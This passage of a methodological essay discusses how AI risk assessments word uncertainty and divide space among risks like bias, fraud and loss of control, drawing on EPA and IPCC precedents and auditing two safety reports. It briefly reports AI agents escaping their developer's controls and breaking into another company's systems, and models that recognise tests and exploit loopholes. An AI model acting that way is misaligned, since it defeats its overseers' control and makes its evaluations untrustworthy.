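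The press release is also worded less carefully than the summary. It gives neglected cybersecurity practices as the "default interpretation" of the incident, but then states, without a level of confidence, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Common Dreams put the claim about unravelling in its headline. A panel that calibrates a brief has to calibrate the press release too, because more people will read it.

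Without a probability, readers also cannot weigh the risk against others. Omitting one may be right for a brief about one incident. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Published forecasts are a record of disagreement, so the Panel could report their range without endorsing any of them.

### The sentence rewritten

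The uniformly hedged sentence needs different changes for each risk. The figures below come from the evidence on the three risks discussed earlier. The confidence level is illustrative, because a real panel would have to grade the claim.

For bias:

> AI systems often treat some groups worse than others (high confidence). Nobody knows how many people lose jobs, loans or medical care as a result, because those affected rarely find out.

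The revised wording replaces "could lead to" with a statement about the present, because researchers have observed the harm. It omits "experts disagree", since the total is uncertain because nobody has measured it. It also replaces "more research is necessary" with the reason the data are missing, so that readers don't mistake missing data for evidence that the harm is small.

For fraud:

> Criminals use AI to defraud people. Americans reported AI-related losses of $893 million to the FBI in 2025, about 5% of their reported losses from cyber-enabled fraud. The loss that AI adds could be much higher than this, because many victims don't notice the AI or don't report the crime. It could also be lower, because some of the scams would have worked without AI.

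The opening claim has no qualifier, which the IPCC's guidance allows when the evidence is overwhelming. A figure with a country, a year and a source replaces "serious consequences". The remaining hedge applies only to how much loss AI adds, and it comes with reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low.

For loss of control:

> In July 2026, AI agents escaped their developer's controls for several days and broke into another company's systems. Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, and experts disagree about how probable one is. In surveys, median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, whether through loss of control or misuse, range from about 2% to 12%, but the evidence for these estimates is weak.

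This version keeps "experts disagree", because here they do, but adds what they disagree about and roughly how widely. It separates the temporary loss from the permanent one, and states both the size of the tail and the weakness of the numbers. The sentence also has to mention that the survey question covers misuse as well, or readers will attribute the whole range to loss of control.

The three rewritten passages are about twice as long as the originals, which is a real drawback in a three-page summary. But they let readers see that the evidence on fraud is firmer than the evidence on a permanent loss of control. Readers can also compare the expected harm from those two risks, since 2% of 800 million people is 16 million expected deaths from AI of all kinds, and each reader can decide what share to assign to loss of control. They still can't rank bias against the other two by expected harm,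 because nobody has measured the total harm from bias.

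## Setting the shares and checking a finished report

Careful wording shows readers how much is known about each risk, but authors must still decide how many pages and summary lines each risk gets. The principles rank the risks differently, so authors who accept more than one need a way to combine them. They can score each risk on every principle and add the scores, give every risk a minimum amount of attention and divide the rest by one rule, or use a different rule for each kind of attention.

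### One weighted score

To give each risk a single score, authors grade it on each principle, multiply each grade by a weight and add up the results. They then divide the pages in proportion to the scores. The example here uses a 60-page report and the earlier rankings of the three test risks. A risk gets three points for ranking first under a principle, two for second and one for third.

| | Strength of evidence | Expected harm | Value of learning more | Pages with equal weights | Pages if evidence counts double |
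|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 17.5 |
| Fraud | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 20 |

Doubling the weight of evidence moves fraud ahead of loss of control, but no risk gains or loses much more than three pages. With either weighting, each risk gets close to 20 pages because the principles largely cancel one another out, so the result differs little from dividing the pages equally.

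The best argument for a score is that outsiders can check it. If the authors publish their grades and weights, a critic can try other weights and see what changes. A rough score could also help a panel with a hundred candidate risks decide which thirty to discuss.

But adding up the grades lets strong evidence make up for minor harm. A thoroughly studied effect that proved trivial gets three points for evidence and one for harm, while a barely studied threat to millions of lives gets one for evidence and three for harm. The totals are equal, yet the trivial effect needs only a sentence, while the threat needs a warning in the summary and further research. The score also partly counts harm twice, because information about a risk is usually worth more when the possible harm is larger.

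### A minimum for every risk

Under this approach, each risk gets a fixed minimum, and one rule divides whatever is left:

pages = m + (T − n × m) × s

Here T is the total number of pages, n the number of risks, m the minimum for each, and s the risk's share under the chosen rule.

When 60 pages were divided purely by expected harm, loss of control got 51 pages if the probability of catastrophe was the survey median and 3 if it was a hundredth of that. With a minimum of 10 pages per risk, the survey median gives loss of control about 36 pages, fraud 14 and bias 10. The lower probability gives them about 12, 36 and 13. The minimum therefore limits how much one bad estimate can distort the shares, and it keeps bias in the report.

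A minimum uses up space quickly when there are many risks. Two pages for each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study would take 48 of the 60 pages. A minimum also rewards people for splitting their favourite risk in two, which gains them m × (1 − s) pages. If "investment scams" and "voice cloning" counted as separate risks, fraud would go from 14 pages to almost 23 in the first case above. Authors can prevent this by fixing the list of risks before they set the minimum.

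### A different rule for each kind of attention

Authors can also use separate scales for evidence and severity. They can base the length of a section on how much research there is to explain, a risk's place in the summary on how severe the harm could be, and follow-up work on the value of information. Bias would then get a long section, because its literature is large and covers many kinds of system. Loss of control would get a shorter section, a sentence near the top of the summary and regular follow-up briefs.

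This keeps errors from spreading. If a forecast of catastrophe turns out to be a hundred times too high, the summary has to change, but the chapters can stay the same length.

Readers may judge a risk's importance by how many pages it gets, whatever the authors intended, so the authors have to explain the rule for length at the front of the report. The rule also reproduces gaps in the literature, such as the lack of studies from poor countries. And a panel could use it to hide a bargain in which one faction gets the pages and another gets the summary. Publishing the rule before anyone drafts a chapter makes that harder.

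Despite these problems, separate rules with a very small minimum seem the best option. Every risk in scope could get at least a paragraph in the body and a sentence in the summary. That is enough to keep a risk visible, but too little to make it worth splitting a category to gain more space.

### The EPA's separate rankings

The EPA faced a similar problem and chose not to combine its rankings. According to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*, the agency's head, Lee Thomas, asked 75 of its professionals in 1986 to examine 31 environmental problems. They published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

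The staff ranked the problems separately for four types of harm: cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as poor visibility or acid rain damage to statues. This meant they did not have to weigh cases of cancer against damaged statues. LSU Law hosts the overview and four technical reports.

Readers could still identify problems that were serious in several ways. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a newsletter, listed those that ranked high for three of the four types of harm or medium for all four. The list included common air pollutants, the loss of the ozone layer and pesticide residues. This test is convenient, but it misses problems that are extreme in only one way, such as an AI risk that threatened millions of lives but caused no other kind of harm.

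The staff then compared their rankings with what the agency was doing and concluded that its priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". For example, they rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites as relatively low ones, while opinion polls showed the opposite order. As Rachel's Hazardous Waste News summarised it, the agency put much of its effort into low-risk problems and gave little attention to many high-risk ones.

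This mismatch doesn't prove that the EPA had its priorities wrong. In the appendix on cancer, EPA staff warned that their ranking was not a list of priorities for regulation. They had left out how far regulation could reduce each risk, what that would cost and what the law allowed the agency to do. They had also relied heavily on professional judgement because the data were poor. A problem can rank low because earlier regulation worked, and cutting that effort might bring the risk back.

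Later readers were less careful. LSU Law says the report became a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections. If an AI assessment isn't allowed to recommend policies, its writers should expect people to treat its shares as recommendations anyway, and should put a warning like the EPA's in the summary rather than an appendix.

The comparison did start a method. Konisky, in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, traces a family of risk rankings back to the 1987 report and says they were meant to help governments decide where to direct their efforts. The EPA's new head, William Reilly, also asked the agency's outside scientists to review the report and compare the risks again using the latest data. The resulting report, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), came out more than a year and a half later. An annual AI assessment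 would need a much faster review.

### The IPCC's key risks

The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts had to pick out the most important risks from chapters on every region and sector. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the chapter by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, did this using four criteria: the magnitude of the harm, its likelihood, its timing, and people's capacity to respond. It applied them by expert judgement rather than by adding up a score.

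Timing and capacity to respond are also useful for setting the shares. If two harms are equally large and likely, but one may occur in two years and the other in thirty, only the first needs a decision now. Capacity to respond can justify either more or less attention. A harm that people can't cope with is worse, which is a reason to give it more attention, but advice on a harm they can cope with is more likely to be used.

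The outcome was a list of eight "representative key risks", including risks to food security, human health and low-lying coasts. The IPCC's *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* presents them together with the more specific risks under each. A minister can remember eight headings, but such broad groups give little guidance on how much space each specific risk should get.

The IPCC also charted the combinations of warming, vulnerability and adaptation that would make each of these risks severe by the end of the century. Each combination has a level of confidence and an indication of how widely it applies. A country can look up its own situation instead of relying on one global ranking.

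An AI panel could copy this approach by replacing warming with the capability of AI systems, vulnerability with how widely people rely on them, and adaptation with safeguards. It might find, for instance, that fraud becomes severe even with today's AI where most people bank by phone and banks make few checks. Loss of control might become severe only with much more capable agents and weak monitoring. The panel could make such statements without estimating a single probability for the whole world, which suits risks that nobody can forecast well, but it would have to say what counts as severe.

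### How to audit a finished report

An audit checks whether the finished text follows the authors' stated rule. The auditor should find that rule before counting anything, because it is easy to invent one afterwards that fits the numbers. For example, the UK government says the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* followed principles and procedures that its chair and advisory panel had agreed, so an auditor of that edition would start by asking for those.

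Next, the auditor chooses a unit of length. Pages are quick to count but include charts and white space, so words are better for comparing chapters. Pages are too coarse for the summary, where most risks get less than half a page, but words or sentences work. The auditor should measure the body and the summary separately.

The auditor then assigns each passage to a risk, using definitions written in advance. It helps if two people do this independently and compare results, because passages on which they disagree probably belong to several risks. Passages about several risks go into a separate category. A risk's share is the length of its text divided by the total length of the text assigned to individual risks. Finally, the auditor compares the shares with the rule.

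### The 2025 and 2026 safety reports

The table applies these steps to the two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. A section's length is the number of pages from its start to the start of the next section. The summary shares are based on the number of words in the paragraph on each risk. For 2025, they exclude separate notes on what had changed since the previous version.

| Section | 2025: pages | 2025: share of summary | 2026: pages | 2026: share of summary |
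|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime, including fraud | 5 (6%) | 7% | 5 (10%) | 7% |
| Manipulation | 5 (6%) | 5% | 7 (14%) | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 7 (8%) | 7% | 7 (14%) | 11% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 (10%) | 11% | 7 (14%) | 15% |
| Reliability | 4 (5%) | 8% | 5 (10%) | 12% |
| Bias | 8 (9%) | 8% | – | – |
| Loss of control | 10 (11%) | 10% | 8 (16%) | 17% |
| Jobs | 9 (10%) | 7% | 5 (10%) | 16% |
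| Human autonomy | – | – | 7 (14%) | 15% |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 (5%) | 10% | – | – |
| Market concentration | 5 (6%) | 6% | – | – |
| Environment | 11 (13%) | 6% | – | – |
| Privacy | 5 (6%) | 9% | – | – |
| Copyright | 5 (6%) | 7% | – | – |
| Total | 87 | about 1,030 words | 51 | about 450 words |

The 2025 edition by Bengio had a section on bias, from page 92 to page 99. The 2026 edition has none, because Bengio and colleagues limited its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as issues covered in 2025 but not in 2026. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, which the footnote doesn't mention. The six missing sections had taken up 38 of the 87 pages.

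The scope rule is hard to apply consistently. Fraud stayed in even though a scammer doesn't need the most capable model to clone a voice, while bias, which the most capable models can still have, was left out. The authors' focus on uncertain issues doesn't explain leaving bias out either, since the total harm from it is very uncertain too. Their practical reason, that they want to complement assessments that consider fairness and human rights, including the UN Panel's, is more convincing. Dividing the work this way makes sense if the Panel covers its share.

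The scope rule determines which risks the report covers, but not how much space each one gets. The 2026 sections are similar in length, at five to eight pages, compared with four to eleven in 2025. One likely reason is that every section has to include updates since the last edition, challenges for policymakers and gaps in the evidence, which works much like a minimum length.

The space given to each risk varies more in the summary. In the 2026 summary, the paragraph on loss of control is more than twice as long as the one on crime. In 2025 the environment has the longest section, but its paragraph in Bengio's summary is among the shortest. This would fit a policy of setting section length by the amount of research and summary length by the stakes. But neither edition states such a policy, so an auditor can't tell whether one was followed.

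### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranged its preliminary report by subject, such as the economy or human rights. The report has no sections on individual risks to compare, so the auditor has to go through it passage by passage.

The Panel also doesn't state its rule, since it never defines the "pressing" opportunities and risks it set out to cover. It plans to publish thematic briefs on "pressing" issues as they arise, which suggests that the word means urgent rather than severe, though a reader could defend either interpretation. The Panel explains only one exclusion, military uses, which its mandate forbids it to cover. An auditor can therefore report the shares but can't say whether they are right.

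In the Panel's summary, four consecutive sentences concern AI agents that violate instructions or escape people's control. Fraud appears once, in a list of malicious uses. No sentence is about AI systems that discriminate, although one mentions weaker performance across languages and cultures. The summary therefore gives some support to the Umeå researchers' complaint that catastrophic risk got too much room.

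The body is more even. Loss of control has one paragraph of about 80 words under its own heading. Biased AI and the right to non-discrimination have two short items totaling about 55 words. Fraud has no heading and little more than a hypothetical example of a mobile-money scam in East Africa. But the definition of bias used here also includes systems that work badly in some languages. The box on languages, which includes the example of mistranslated antibiotics, has about 150 words, and the Panel returns to the subject several times. With this material included, bias gets well over twice as many words as the paragraph on loss of control.

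The International AI Safety Report dropped an eight-page section on bias partly because the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would consider such concerns. The Panel's first report has a few sentences on discrimination and somewhat more on languages. That report covers everything in 36 pages and the Panel calls it preliminary, so the gap may close. The Panel says its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Until then, neither assessment covers discrimination in any depth. The two bodies share a chair, so they could easily agree in writing on who covers what.

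### How an audit misleads

A risk's share of a report can rise even when the risk gets fewer pages. Loss of control went from 10 pages in 2025 to 8 in 2026, but its share rose from 11% to 16% because the rest of the report shrank more. Among the seven topics that have a section in both editions, its share fell from 20% to 18%. Someone could quote the first pair of percentages to show that the report increasingly focuses on loss of control, or the second to show the opposite.

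The result also depends on how the risks are grouped. The sections on malicious use, which include fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, take up 26 pages in each edition. That is 30% of the risk pages in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Loss of control has the longest section in 2026, but if an auditor merged crime with cyberattacks, the combined section would be the longest, at 12 pages.

Counting sections instead of pages gives writers a reason to split sections, because splitting one raises its topic's share without adding any text. Malicious use has four of the eight risk sections in 2026, or 50%. Splitting the section on biological and chemical weapons in two would have given it five of nine, or 56%.

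Text that concerns several risks is the hardest to classify. The longest sentence in the 2026 summary's paragraph on loss of control is about models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This behaviour could hide dangerous capabilities of any kind, including those useful for making weapons. If that sentence counts as general text, loss of control drops from 17% of the summary words to 10%, and from first place among the eight risks to sixth.

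The same problem is larger in the body. The 2026 chapter on managing risks is about 50 pages long, almost as long as all the risk sections together. In 2025, privacy had five pages in the risk sections and another six, on technical methods for protecting it, in the risk management chapter. Counting all eleven would give privacy more pages than loss of control has in its own section, but this would be unfair because other parts of the risk management chapter, such as the pages on monitoring, are also relevant to loss of control.

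Length can also reflect how hard something is to explain. In the 2026 summary, more than a quarter of the paragraph on loss of control defines the term, whereas fraud needs no definition. The 11 pages on the environment in the 2025 report had to cover energy, water and raw materials, as well as uses of AI that could help the environment, so their number doesn't show that the report judged environmental harm to be the worst risk.

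Automatic word searches make these problems worse. The 2026 summary uses "bias" only in the term "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The UN Panel's summary uses the word in a promise to evaluate the data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. A search for "bias" would count both as coverage of unfair treatment but miss the passages on languages.

Page counts are unreliable for short sections. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the section on bias starts on page 49, the one on loss of control on page 51 and the next on page 54. Subtracting the start pages gives two pages for bias and three for loss of control, but sections can start partway down a page, so each length could be wrong by almost a page either way and the two sections might be equally long. An auditor should ignore differences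 of a page and count words wherever a close comparison matters.

Audits are still useful despite these problems. Whatever unit or categories an audit uses, it will show that the topic of bias disappeared from the 2026 edition and that the UN summary has no sentence on discrimination. But a difference of two or three percentage points between sections usually means nothing.

### When new evidence should change the shares

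New evidence keeps arriving after the writing ends. Writing for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) ended on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a two-page note saying that the results were relevant to jobs, loss of control and energy use, among other risks, and asked readers to keep them in mind. In October 2025 the team published a First Key Update to the report, on capabilities and their implications for risks.

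Authors can change some kinds of attention faster than others. They can start a brief within weeks and correct a sentence in the online summary within days, but rebalancing the chapters usually has to wait for the next edition. It therefore makes sense to respond to new evidence with follow-up work first, then revise the summary, and change the chapters last.

Each change should be judged by the rule for the kind of attention it affects. For example, the attack on Hugging Face justifies a new sentence in the summary. It also justifies a brief, because its cause matters to developers and regulators. But it doesn't justify doubling the chapter's length, because one incident takes only a few pages to explain.

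Evidence that repeats what is already known shouldn't change the shares. If the FBI reports next year that AI was again involved in 5% of fraud losses, the assessment needs only an updated figure. Publicity shouldn't change the shares either, or they will follow public opinion, as the EPA's priorities did.

A risk's share of the report must also be able to fall. If studies in several other countries found as little effect on jobs as those in Denmark, the authors could move jobs down the summary, even though the new studies might lengthen the section. Authors rarely volunteer to cut their own topic, so it is better to agree in advance which findings would reduce its share.

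### A checklist

For authors, before drafting:

1. List the risks in scope and define each one. Say which risks you are leaving out, why, and who covers them. Ask the other body whether it agrees.
2. Write down a rule for length, a rule for the summary and a rule for follow-up work, and publish them with the outline.
3. Set a small minimum for every risk on the list, and don't let anyone split a risk afterwards to get a second one.
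4. Keep deaths, money and violations of rights in separate columns. If you do combine them, publish the exchange rate.
5. Try other weights or probabilities. If a risk's place in the summary changes, tell readers what it depends on.

For reviewers of a finished draft:

6. Find the stated rules before you count. If there are none, report that instead of guessing.
7. Count words in the body and in the summary separately, and have two people assign the passages.
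8. Put text that concerns several risks in its own category, then check how much the shares change if you assign it differently.
9. Compare with the previous edition twice, once for all the risks and once for those that appear in both.
10. Look for risks that have a section but no sentence in the summary, and for risks in scope that have neither.
11. Before you call a long section a sign of priority, check whether the subject is simply complicated.

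For both, between editions:

12. Start follow-up work when new evidence could change a decision, or when someone observes a harm that was previously only conjectural.
13. Revise the summary when the evidence changes what is at stake or makes one of its sentences false.
14. Change the length of a chapter when there is more, or less, to explain.
15. Leave the shares alone when a finding only repeats earlier ones, however much publicity it gets.
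16. Record each change and the evidence behind it, including the cuts.
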